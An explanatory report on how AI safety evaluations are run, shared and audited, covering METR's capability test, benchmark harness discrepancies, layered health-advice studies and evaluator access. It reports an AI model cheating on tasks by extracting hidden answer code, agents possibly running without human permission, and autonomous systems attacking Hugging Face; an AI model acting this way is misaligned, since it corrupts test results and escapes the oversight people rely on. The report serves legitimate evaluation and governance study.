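# Sharing, checking and reporting AI safety evaluations

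## What a safety evaluation is and why its results are hard to share

An AI safety evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something dangerous, tends to misbehave, or has safeguards that hold. The companies that build the most capable models run these tests before release, and some make the release depend on the results. Governments, universities and specialist organisations also run tests. Many of these groups need to know the same things about the same few models, so they have good reason to share test questions, software, scores and the models' individual answers. But they keep much of this work to themselves. Even when they share a score, it means little without an account of how the testers got it, and that account is often missing or secret.

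### One evaluation, from question to score

In June 2026, METR, a non-profit that tests how much AI models can do on their own, examined GPT-5.6 Sol, then a new model from OpenAI (METR, 2026). METR wanted to know whether the model could fully automate AI research and development, and whether it had reached the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities. Nobody can test for that directly, so METR gave the model a suite of software tasks and estimated its "time horizon", the task length, measured in the hours a person would need, at which the model succeeds half the time.

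A language model on its own only produces text. To have it write and run code for hours, testers use a harness, which is software that supplies prompts and tools, keeps a memory, retries failed steps and runs the loop in which the model acts. METR has a harness of a common type called ReAct, and OpenAI sent it a guide to setting up Codex, OpenAI's own coding harness. OpenAI also gave METR the model's raw reasoning text and a "railfree" version of the model, presumably one without the usual safeguards. Such access helps with elicitation, which means trying to draw out the best performance, or the worst failure, that a model is capable of. Without it, a model may score low only because it refused the tasks or lost track of what it was doing.

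Scoring the evaluation was difficult because GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested on its ReAct harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, but it also calculated the results under two other rules.

| How METR treated cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
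|---|---|---|
| As failures (the standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

Every row uses the same model and tasks, but the estimate varies more than twentyfold depending on the rule. METR considered none of the three numbers robust. It still concluded that the model fell short of the threshold, based on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared with it, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

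METR's last step was to publish a report. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text first. METR said the review changed none of its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that depended on non-public information. It also said the public should not treat the exercise as formal oversight.

### Kinds of test

METR's evaluation was mainly a capability test, which measures what a model can do when testers try hard to make it succeed. A propensity test measures what a model tends to do without being told to, such as deceiving its user or hiding a mistake. A safeguard test measures whether filters, monitors and trained refusals still work when someone tries to get past them.

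The distinction affects when a test should take place. *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, places capability tests before the developer adds safeguards and safeguard tests afterwards, repeated whenever the model or its tools change. It also separates evaluations by method. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so models can be compared. In red-teaming, people look for weaknesses by acting as attackers. An uplift study is a controlled trial with human subjects. For example, one group might attempt steps of a laboratory protocol with an AI model and another with only web search. The difference between the groups' results indicates how much risk the model adds.

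Outside testing covers the three kinds unevenly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that it concentrates on capability and, increasingly, on propensity, with little attention to how companies manage risk internally. Propensity tests have the least settled methods. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives detailed advice on capability and safeguard tests but leaves how to test propensity as an open question, partly because a harness that supports longer work may also change which unintended behaviour appears.

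### Who does the testing

Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train models and are the first to test them. This testing is called first-party evaluation. Product makers build services on models they often did not train. Their role is easy to overlook, but Miriam Vogel of the non-profit EqualAI told Axios in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that most people encounter AI through banks, social media platforms and news organisations.

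Independent evaluators carry out third-party evaluations, with or without the developer's help. METR lists its September 2026 test of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 as a partnership, and its June 2025 test of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen as done without company involvement. Academic researchers write many of the benchmarks and much of the open test software. Government institutes test for dangers to the public. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, built a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which it thinks would take a person about 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. Standards bodies, such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, set common terms and procedures for the other groups.

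*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) maps what each of these groups can observe. A developer has its internal test results, its user data and everything public, while a regulator has leaderboards, technical reports, audits, incident reports and the press. The regulator cannot observe a model's capabilities directly, so it depends on results that others produce.

### One model, two scores

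Problems can arise when a result passes from one group to another, as happened in 2023 with LLaMA, a family of language models from Meta. The paper describing them, *LLaMA* (2023), reported that the largest model, with 65 billion parameters, scored 63.4% on MMLU, a benchmark of four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The same model scored far lower on a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, and users wanted to know why.

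Hugging Face ran the MMLU benchmark through three programs and published the comparison in *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*. The original code, from the Berkeley team that wrote MMLU, gave LLaMA 65B a score of 63.6. HELM, a test suite from Stanford, gave it 63.7. The leaderboard's own scores came from a harness built by the non-profit EleutherAI, which gave the model 48.8.

All three programs used the same questions. Their prompts differed slightly. One left out the line naming the subject, and two put the word "Question" before the question. They also used different methods to decide which answer the model had given. A language model assigns a probability to every piece of text that might come next. The Berkeley code compared only the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D. HELM took the text the model would have written and gave a point only if it was the correct letter.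 EleutherAI's code compared the probabilities of the complete answers, including both the letter and the wording.

The choice affected models differently. LLaMA 65B scored 15 points lower on the EleutherAI harness than on HELM, while Falcon-40B scored only 4 points lower and so moved ahead of it. GPT-NeoX-20B, a weaker model, scored almost 8 points higher. No conversion factor could have turned one set of scores into the other. A team that had reproduced LLaMA perfectly and compared its score on the EleutherAI harness with the one in Meta's paper would have concluded that its training had failed.

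Volunteers soon rewrote EleutherAI's MMLU code to match the original, and Hugging Face began rerunning the models. But in 2024 Stanford CRFM, in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, was still objecting that developers reported MMLU scores with non-standard prompts. The gap between a model's scores under different setups can be larger today, because a harness for an agent does far more than read off the letter of a multiple-choice answer. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, reported that the OpenAI model scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness and almost full marks with a custom-built one.

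A score is therefore usable only if it comes with the exact version of the model, the harness and its version, the prompts, and the rule for marking answers. Scores for agents also need to come with the budget. The UK AI Security Institute noted that extra budget used to make little difference in tests of hacking ability, because models got stuck early, and that this appears to have changed since November 2025. In one of its simulated networks, according to OpenAI, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens (fragments of text) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest limit. Such a score is a lower bound on what the model can do, but a reader who doesn't know the budget can easily mistake it for the maximum.

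The individual answers matter as well, because an average alone isn't enough to recalculate a result under different rules. METR could recalculate its result for GPT-5.6 Sol under three rules only because it had a record of every attempt.

### What keeps results apart

Safety evaluation results are hard to share partly because they are recorded in different formats. Developers describe their tests in system cards, the documents they publish with a model, while leaderboards use web tables and each evaluation harness writes its own kind of log. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026), a project to bring results into one common format, counted 31 formats in the material it gathered. Anyone comparing results across formats must first convert them, and often finds that the settings are missing.

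Confidentiality is harder to fix because some of it is justified. METR thinks it reasonable for developers to check a report for trade secrets. A full account of how testers broke a safeguard would also help attackers. Published test questions can end up in training data, and a later model may then score well from memory. This problem, called contamination, is one of several that can make a test less valid. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, the European Union's Code of Practice for AI requires signatories in most cases to bring in independent evaluators, who must follow strict security and confidentiality protocols.

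A developer has the fullest evidence about its own model but also gains from a reassuring result. Outsiders could correct for this if they didn't depend on developers, but according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), independent evaluation relies on the goodwill of a small group of companies, which control the terms of access. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* that the companies under evaluation, together with institutions in a few rich countries, also control most of the other resources a test needs, including computing power, data and funding.

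OpenAI asks outside evaluators of its models to run at least a baseline through Codex, its own product. The technical case is sound, because a bare harness can understate what users will get from the model. But it also means that the company being tested helps choose the tool used to test it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) develops one proposed remedy, which is to give outside evaluators deep access to a company's internal systems, documents and staff.

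### Why nobody builds the shared parts alone

Common formats, open harnesses and well-maintained benchmarks would ease at least the clerical difficulty. Batzner and colleagues call this infrastructure a public good, something everyone needs but no single party has enough reason to pay for. If a common format cost $200,000 to build and saved ten laboratories $30,000 each, the laboratories would gain $100,000 as a group, but any one that paid for it alone would lose $170,000.

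Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, put the argument in the standard form of economics. Let *B* be the validity of a benchmark, *I* the investment in it, *V(B)* its value to society and *C(I)* the cost. Society does best by investing until the next dollar brings in exactly what it costs:

*V′(B) · ∂B/∂I = C′(I)*

A private producer captures only a fraction α of the value, with α between 0 and 1, and so stops where

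*α · V′(B) · ∂B/∂I = C′(I)*

The left side is now smaller at every level of investment, while the cost side is the same, so the producer stops investing earlier and the benchmark ends up less valid than everyone together would have wanted. In their model, this shortfall matters more as AI improves, because only questions near the limit of what AI systems can do still distinguish one system from another, and few experts can write such questions.

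The conclusion depends on α being well below 1, which Esposito and Zhang assume but do not measure. A company that sells access to a private benchmark may capture a good share of its value. Some work also gets done despite underinvestment, as when volunteers repaired the EleutherAI harness. The argument fits infrastructure such as file formats better than test questions, because a format stays as useful when more people use it, while a question loses value as it spreads. Esposito and Zhang therefore recommend open procedures, protected questions and public or quasi-public money.

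### What sharing is for

The most obvious benefit of sharing results is saving money. Batzner and colleagues estimated that rerunning the roughly 230,000 model-benchmark pairings in their collection would cost about $4,100 with a very cheap model and $368,000 with an expensive one whose answers a second model grades. Both estimates assume short questions and answers, so even the higher one comes to $1.60 per pairing. Tests of agents cost far more. In the same collection, a single run of GPT-5.4 on the CocoaBench benchmark cost $342. The UK AI Security Institute has warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", as MLex reported in *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). When groups cannot see each other's results, these are the tests they can least afford to repeat.

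Sharing also lets people compare results and find mistakes. Users noticed the problem with the MMLU scores because they could compare a leaderboard with a published paper. Developers make mistakes too. In September 2026, OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's published scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, after finding that it had misconfigured the test. A reader who sees only the final percentage is unlikely to notice such an error.

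The remaining purpose is to give decision-makers usable evidence. European law requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them, and developers have written capability thresholds into their own release policies. The officials and executives who apply these rules rarely run the tests themselves. For GPT-5.6 Sol, they would need the 11.3-hour figure, the scoring rule behind it, and METR's statement that it did not consider the figure robust.

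## Who should test what: developers, product makers and public bodies

Developers are the obvious candidates to run the evaluations that officials and executives rely on, because they know their models best. But a developer testing a model in-house cannot observe how a worried patient will describe her symptoms to it, or what happens to hospitals when millions of patients do so. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) divide the work to account for this limit in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*. They all worked at Google DeepMind, itself a developer, which may have influenced their choice to give developers the first job.

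### Three layers of testing

The scheme sorts tests by what the tester examines. The capability layer covers the model and its parts, including its outputs, training data and filters. The human interaction layer covers people using the system and the effects on them. The systemic impact layer covers the institutions, economy and natural environment around the system. The idea comes from safety engineering, where checking each component separately doesn't show that a complex system is safe, because accidents also arise from how components and people interact.

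| Layer | Methods | Who leads | Where the data are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Human annotation, benchmarks, adversarial testing | Model developer | With the developer: training data, unreleased versions, internal scores |
| Human interaction | Behavioural experiments, user research, monitoring of real use | Application developer (the product maker) | With the product maker: conversations and usage records |
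| Systemic impact | Pilot studies, impact assessments, forecasts and simulations | Governments and other third parties | Split between public statistics and company records |

Each method has its own weakness. Benchmarks are easy to repeat but leave out how people use the system in practice. Behavioural experiments can isolate a cause, such as excessive trust in a confident answer, but people may act differently outside the laboratory. Monitoring captures real behaviour but rarely shows what caused it. At the systemic layer, an impact assessment made after release is based on real events, so it comes too late to prevent the harm it finds. Forecasts come early enough but depend heavily on their assumptions.

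### Health advice, layer by layer

Health advice is a good test of the scheme because researchers have now studied it at all three layers. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) covers two of them. Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. To test capability, the researchers then gave the full scenarios to GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. On average, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%.

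To test the human interaction layer, the researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK. Some consulted one of the three models about a scenario, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches. People using a model named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. The groups did not differ significantly on the course of action.

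The transcripts show how communication between users and models failed. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out information the model needed. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds to three-quarters of all conversations, but users often left it out of their final answer. When two users described symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

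Bean and colleagues tested two ways a developer might predict such failures without recruiting anyone. The first was to use the models' scores on medical exam questions, which were largely uncorrelated with how well people did when using the models. The second was to use simulated patients, played by another language model. These named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, but they struggled with different scenarios than people did.

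These models date from 2024. A more recent benchmarking study, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, tested newer ones on respiratory questions. ChatGPT-5.5 rated the urgency too low in 4 of 50 high-risk cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11. The study updates only the capability layer, so it doesn't show whether ordinary users benefit more from the models now than they did in 2024.

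Evidence at the systemic layer is harder to get. Weidinger and colleagues count hospital and clinic pilots as systemic evaluations because the pilots measure effects on the provision of care. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in 16 Kenyan clinics run by the company Penda Health. In the trial, 52 clinicians used a GPT-4o tool that checked their notes and raised colour-coded alerts, and 51 worked without it. Among about 9,300 patients, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of those in the AI group and 2.0% of the rest. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds ratio for treatment failure was 0.77, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.08. The tool may therefore have helped a little or not at all. Expert reviewers found better diagnoses, notes and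 treatment plans in the AI group.

Even this large trial was too small to measure the outcomes that matter most. Simulations after the trial indicated that detecting a modest difference in rare events such as deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients. A trial in one private, urban network also cannot establish what happens to a national health service when the public starts asking chatbots for advice. That requires linking hospital records, which usually do not show who consulted a chatbot first, to the chatbot company's records, which do not show who then went to hospital. A public body is most likely to have the authority to link them.

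### Why the roles overlap

Weidinger and colleagues assign the lead at each layer to whoever is best placed to act. Developers know and control what they build. Product makers know what their product is for and who uses it. Governments have a duty to protect the public, can follow effects for years and often have the relevant statistics.

The group that leads one kind of testing need not do all of it, though. The makers of the Kenyan tool, for example, wrote instructions to align GPT-4o with Kenyan treatment guidelines and set the rules for the tool's alerts. The resulting system was not quite the one OpenAI had tested, so some capability testing became their responsibility. Product makers also hold usage records that may be needed to study systemic impact. Regulators may want to test human interaction themselves where mistakes are dangerous, and independent auditors have good reason to repeat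 capability tests.

The developer's tests of the model, the product maker's tests of the product and the government's monitoring of what happens can also run in parallel. A psychologist can study over-trust with existing chatbots before a new model is ready, and an economist can study the effects of a comparable technology. Both early and late tests are worth doing, because early ones have more influence on the design and late ones are more accurate. Later findings can also change what the developer trains and tests for. If patients leave out symptoms, the developer can train the model to ask the right follow-up questions, as a doctor would, and test whether it does.

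All this depends on the parties sharing information. A product maker needs the developer's test results for the languages and groups its product serves, a list of known failures, and notice when the model changes. Because models can change, Agweyu and colleagues tied their findings to the May 2025 release of GPT-4o. The developer needs reports of failures in use. Public bodies need all of this information, plus figures on how many people use the system and for what.

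The cost rises from layer to layer, but not always steeply. Developers already have the computers and engineers that benchmarks require. Bean and colleagues paid participants £2.25 each, about £3,000 in total, not counting the doctors' and researchers' time. The Kenyan trial involved follow-up calls to thousands of patients on days 3 and 14, and needed an outside sponsor, the non-profit PATH. In the memo *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues at Oxford and elsewhere note an argument that AI companies should bear most of the cost of evaluation, since they gain most from the models. But the researchers distinguish paying for a test from carrying it out, and warn that an evaluator who depends on fees from AI companies has a reason to please them.

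### Tests for training and tests for assurance

Developers use many evaluations to improve a model while they are building it. They run a test, change the model, run the test again and keep the changes that raise the score. Weidinger and colleagues distinguish these development tests from assurance tests, which are meant to show other people whether the finished system is safe. They argue that the same test cannot serve both purposes, because a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure (Goodhart's law).

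A simple model shows why. Suppose that a version's score *S* is the sum of the quality the test is meant to measure, *T*, and an error *E* that comes from the particular questions chosen:

*S = T + E*

A developer trains many versions and keeps the one with the highest *S*. That version probably has a high *T*, but it probably also has a high *E*, because luck with the questions helped it to the top. If *T* and *E* are independent and normally distributed, with variances σ²(T) and σ²(E), then a version that scores *d* points above average has an expected true advantage of

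*d · σ²(T) / (σ²(T) + σ²(E))*

With equal variances, this is half of *d*, so a version that scores ten points above average is really only about five points better. Training directly on the test's questions makes the problem worse because it raises *E* even without luck.

If the chosen version then takes a second test that the developer has never used, its expected score is about five points above average, which is the true figure. The second test has errors too, but they didn't affect the choice. This correction works only if the errors of the two tests are unrelated. A secret test made from the same template as the public one would share many of its errors, and a developer who could reconstruct the secret questions would soon be training towards them. Weidinger and colleagues therefore want assurance tests that developers can neither obtain nor reverse-engineer, and they want models to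 be judged by people who didn't build them.

Weidinger and colleagues observe that developers sometimes take an evaluation written to inform decisions and start using it to guide training. Its score then no longer offers the same assurance, even though the test looks the same, so anyone relying on the score needs to know how the developer has used the test.

### Designing a test and running it

The three-layer scheme mostly concerns who carries out an evaluation. Someone must also design it, which means describing how a harm could come about, turning that description into questions or tasks, choosing an elicitation method and setting the scoring rules. The people who design an evaluation can be different from those who run it. For example, the doctors who wrote the scenarios for Bean and colleagues needed medical knowledge but no access to a model.

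These roles can't always be fully separated. Elicitation can take repeated trials on a particular model, so the test's designer may need as much access to it as the person who runs the final test. Whoever interprets the score also has to understand how the designer built the test.

Thurnherr and colleagues compare four ways of organising test design. A government AI safety institute can design a test alone, which gives it independence and lets it use classified information, but this is expensive. It can hire experts to work with it, which adds specialist knowledge but requires coordination. Grants to outside groups encourage new methods but leave the funder with less control over quality. Finally, the AI company can design the test cheaply and with great expertise, but it has an obvious conflict of interest.

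The memo refers to nine criteria for choosing among them but lists only eight in detail. Four concern the risk: the expertise it demands, the secrecy of the information involved, the urgency of the test, and how strongly the designer wants to prevent the harm. The other four concern the method: its cost, the model access and technical skill it requires, and how easily someone else can verify that the test works.

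Officials apply the criteria in two steps. They first ask which organisations have the skills, clearances, access and money to design the test. They then look for the most suitable of these, meaning one that would work quickly and is independent enough given the severity of the risk. If the best candidate has a conflict of interest, they ask whether a public body would notice a defective test, and how soon.

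The memo recommends different groups for two tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The first uses deep access to the model to check whether it can give detailed instructions for an advanced weapon. This may require classified knowledge, so the memo assigns it to government institutes. The second is an uplift study, which tests whether a model helps people who have only unclassified information. For this, the memo recommends paying several outside groups to design studies, and perhaps also requiring companies to design some that others can verify.

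The uplift study shows a weakness in assigning tests by layer alone. It measures what people achieve with a model, so it belongs to the human interaction layer, which product makers are supposed to lead. But a company that sells a customer-service chatbot has neither the expertise nor much reason to study biological weapons. For deliberate misuse, the Oxford criteria give a more sensible answer, but they are unweighted. Urgency may favour a company that can start tomorrow, while the severity of the risk favours a government institute that would take a year. Thurnherr and colleagues acknowledge that the framework is not detailed enough to settle every case.

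### What developers want from outsiders

In its report on third-party assessments, the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' industry body, describes three uses for outside testing.

Confirmation means checking the developer's own work. Assessors may rerun its tests, review whether the tests measure the right thing, or examine the reasoning that leads from results to a claim of safety. Robustness means testing the same claim with different methods chosen by the assessor, or red-teaming the safeguards. Supplementation means outsiders contribute expertise or staff time to the developer's internal tests. For example, a biosecurity specialist may help design a test.

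Of the three kinds of third-party assessment, only robustness testing comes close to what Weidinger and colleagues mean by assurance. If a developer has trained a model towards a test, an assessor who reruns the test correctly will get the same inflated score. A review of the method might catch the problem, provided the developer discloses how it used the test. A developer can also train towards a test that an outsider designs for its internal use, as it can with any other development test. Confirmation and supplementation are still useful; rerunning a test, for example, catches coding errors and fragile prompts. But "a third party assessed the model" could describe any of the three, so readers need to know which kind of assessment was done.

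The Forum also lets developers decide the timing and depth of outside testing, which it says complements internal safety work but does not replace it. Under those terms, an assessor's independence depends on access and contracts.

### When the best-informed party has the most to lose

The main objection to this division of labour is that the developer knows the most about the system but also has an interest in favourable results. The problem is worse when one company fills several roles, which Weidinger and colleagues say often happens.

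OpenAI, for example, trains its models and also runs ChatGPT Health, a consumer product it launched in January 2026, so it leads at two layers and holds the records for both. When the companies are separate, the product maker can at least demand test results before it buys, but here that exchange takes place inside one firm. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports an outside test of the product using 60 scenarios written by clinicians. The product recognised classic emergencies such as stroke, but it rated 52% of emergencies as less urgent than they were. It advised some patients with impending respiratory failure to get checked within 24 to 48 hours. Messages offering help in a suicidal crisis appeared more often when the patient described no specific method than when the patient described one. The scenarios involved no real users, so most of the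 human interaction layer is still left to OpenAI to test.

Penda Health combines roles differently, as it runs both the tool and the clinics that use it. According to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), Penda's early testing showed that the tool had to step in at key decisions without wearing clinicians down with alerts, and gave its quality team the confidence to continue. Penda was the right party to do this development testing. A later study of about 40,000 visits to its clinics linked an almost identical tool to fewer diagnostic and treatment errors. In the randomised trial, research assistants telephoned the patients and an independent panel of doctors judged the outcomes, with neither group knowing which clinicians had the tool. The trial found no clear benefit to patients. Anyone who had read only the earlier study would have expected a clearer benefit, but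 the two studies measured different things, so the contrast doesn't prove that the earlier one was biased.

Kenya's medical device regulator did not take part because it had decided the tool was outside its remit. Universities, a research institute and a non-profit did much of the work that the three-layer scheme assigns to product makers and governments.

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 sources that appeared after release, most of them from third parties. It graded the detail of their reporting on seven subjects, including bias, privacy and environmental costs, on a scale from 0 to 3. Developers averaged 0.77 and third parties 2.64.

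That comparison makes the third parties look better than it should. The researchers found third-party studies by searching for each subject, so they included a study of bias because it reported on bias. But they gave a developer's report a zero for every subject it left out. The grades also measure detail, not the quality of the tests. The study did not cover dangerous capabilities such as help with weapons.

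Developers' average grade for environmental costs fell from 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 in the same quarter of 2025. The first figure is based on only four models, but some companies were clearly able to report these costs and later stopped. One employee told the researchers that the environment had become "a touchy subject". Another said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".

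Independent testers can fill some of these gaps in developers' reporting. They can measure bias in a model's answers without the developer's help, but they cannot find out how much electricity its training used or what the company paid the people who labelled its data. Only 8% of developers' reports mentioned such labour, and third parties had published almost nothing on it. Where only the developer has the information, the remedy has to be a duty to disclose it. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that governments require companies to report the evaluations they develop, and perhaps to register internal safety evaluations in advance. A regulator could then notice when the results of a registered test were never published.

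## Access and independence for outside evaluators

Even when the law requires a company to publish a result, the result comes from the company itself. To check it, an outside evaluator needs access to the model and the people who built it, and a contract that lets the evaluator report unwelcome findings. In September 2026, several developers promised to let evaluators work inside their companies with roughly the same access as an employee. By mid-November, Anthropic and OpenAI had both begun doing this, on different terms.

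### What an evaluator may receive

An evaluator with no access before release has to test the public product like any other customer. The product comes with safeguards, so if it refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, the evaluator can't tell whether the model could explain it without them. Limits on the number of requests may keep the sample too small for a firm result. By the time the evaluator finds any danger, the model is already available to the public.

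*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides what a developer can give an evaluator into access to the model, information about it, and time. With black-box access, the evaluator sends prompts and reads the outputs, sometimes including the chain of thought (the text a model writes while reasoning). The developer may also supply a "helpful-only" version that does not refuse, or switch off the filters. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities of possible next words. With white-box access, the evaluator can inspect the whole system, including its activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer), and can fine-tune the model (train it further).

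Each addition makes new tests possible. Reasoning text helps evaluators tell whether a model refused a task or couldn't do it. Token probabilities help them measure rare behaviour. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, an evaluator who can only read outputs has about a 10% chance of seeing it in 1,000 tries, and needs about 30,000 tries for a 95% chance. An evaluator who can read the probabilities can calculate the answer's likelihood directly by multiplying those of its successive tokens, but only for wording chosen in advance.

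Fine-tuning a model shows what a determined attacker could do with a copy of it. OpenAI ran fine-tuning experiments itself before releasing gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download, and METR (2025) reviewed the method. OpenAI's guidelines kept the review narrow. METR made 17 recommendations and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account of the review.

Documents and interviews help an evaluator decide where to look, and in some assessments they supply most of the evidence. When METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, it worked mainly from Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview with one employee, and what it already knew about earlier models and trends. It also had ten business days to run a few tests of its own on the model, and could see its reasoning. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research, a British evaluator,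 and the UK AI Security Institute each got less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, while the longest assessments run past 20 business days. With more time, an evaluator can fix a broken test and run it again, or design one for the specific model.

### What "appropriate" access might mean

Under the EU's Code of Practice, companies should give evaluators "appropriate" access. This may mean best practice, the state of the art, or "other more innovative processes", but the Code does not define any of these. Charnock and colleagues propose an access level for each.

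| Level | What the evaluator gets | Matching term in the Code | Where it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access, minimal information | Best practice | A minor update, or a new model with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box access, substantial information | State of the art | A release with a significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box access, comprehensive information | More innovative processes | A step change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the result |

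If an evaluator gets a model to produce a working cyberattack, that shows the model can do it, whatever the evaluator's level of access. The levels differ mainly in how much a clean result rules out. At AL1, a clean result means that a few people who knew little about the system tested it from the outside and found no problem. At AL2, it rules out more, because the evaluator can target weak points revealed in the company's own documents and draw out more of the model's ability. At AL3, the evaluator can also look inside the model and retrain it, though Charnock and colleagues say only that this level "likely" gives the most accurate assessment. More access can also correct false alarms, because evaluators have the time and context to check a frightening result.

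The match with the Code is their own interpretation, and they expect the standards to change. Awkwardly, the match makes "best practice" the name of the weakest level, so a company that offered black-box access and a thin briefing could truthfully use the phrase.

### The evaluator as a security risk

Developers have reasons to limit evaluators' access. Someone who can fine-tune a model and study its filters learns how to defeat them, and a leak would pass that knowledge to attackers. Even grey-box access can expose trade secrets, since researchers have worked out details of a model's size and architecture from its output probabilities. A dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a crime. Evaluators who work for several developers may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to the next.

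Outside evaluators are also targets for attackers. METR (2026) disclosed that in March 2026 attackers stole a key that gave it access to public models and ran up a large bill. In May attackers probed its systems and tried, but failed, to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that neither incident compromised sensitive information, but it called both near-misses and spent more on security.

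Other industries already handle such risks. Charnock and colleagues list temporary accounts that expire, permissions limited to what the task requires, logs of every file an auditor opens, and supervised reading rooms. A developer can also let evaluators run certain internal measurements through a controlled interface without giving them the model's weights, which are the numbers that make up the trained model and what a thief would want. METR (2026) limits what its own staff know. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved learn about an unreleased model, and they discuss it under a codename.

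These measures take staff time on both sides, and the more ambitious ones aren't ready. Secure enclaves, which are sealed computing environments for running a test without exposing the model or the data, still require all parties to be online together. Charnock and colleagues nevertheless think leaks are unlikely and the risks are manageable. They point out that companies already undergo outside assessments that no law requires, which suggests that the companies think the benefits justify the effort. This is weaker evidence about white-box access, because companies have mostly withheld it.

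### How much an audit takes on trust

An evaluator with full access to a model's weights may still have to take the company's word that its customers use those same weights. *Frontier AI Auditing* addresses this by grading audits on four AI Assurance Levels, according to how much the auditor takes on trust.

At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At AAL-2, they see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole, including its security, its safety decisions and the models it uses only in-house. At AAL-3, they leave fewer assumptions unchecked, and at AAL-4, they can rule out any significant deception by the company.

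The paper recommends AAL-1, which it describes as the peak of current practice, as the baseline for every developer within about a year of the leading edge. AAL-2 is the near-term goal for the most advanced companies. The argument for AAL-2 is that a model can do harm without ever reaching a customer, for instance if someone steals it or if it misbehaves while working inside the company, and a test of the released product would miss this. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was an early exercise with similar scope. It assessed companies instead of single models and examined whether their internal AI agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start running without human knowledge or permission.

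The upper two levels are not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. To rule out deception, an auditor would have to find things the company had hidden, such as an undisclosed model or an altered log. It would also have to draw conclusions from material too sensitive for the company to hand over. An AI system could analyse such material and pass on only a summary, but the auditor would then have to trust the AI system. The paper therefore recommends research funding and pilot audits before anyone relies on these levels.

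Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce co-wrote the paper, and all three organizations would get work from wider auditing, but its point about timing still holds. AI systems change so often that an audit can become misleading within days or weeks, so the paper proposes that findings lapse automatically when their assumptions fail. A visiting auditor with ten days of access cannot keep up with those changes, which is a good argument for having evaluators stay on.

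### Evaluators move in

According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outsiders "employee-like access" after details emerged of an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's autonomous systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded evaluators whether or not others followed. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

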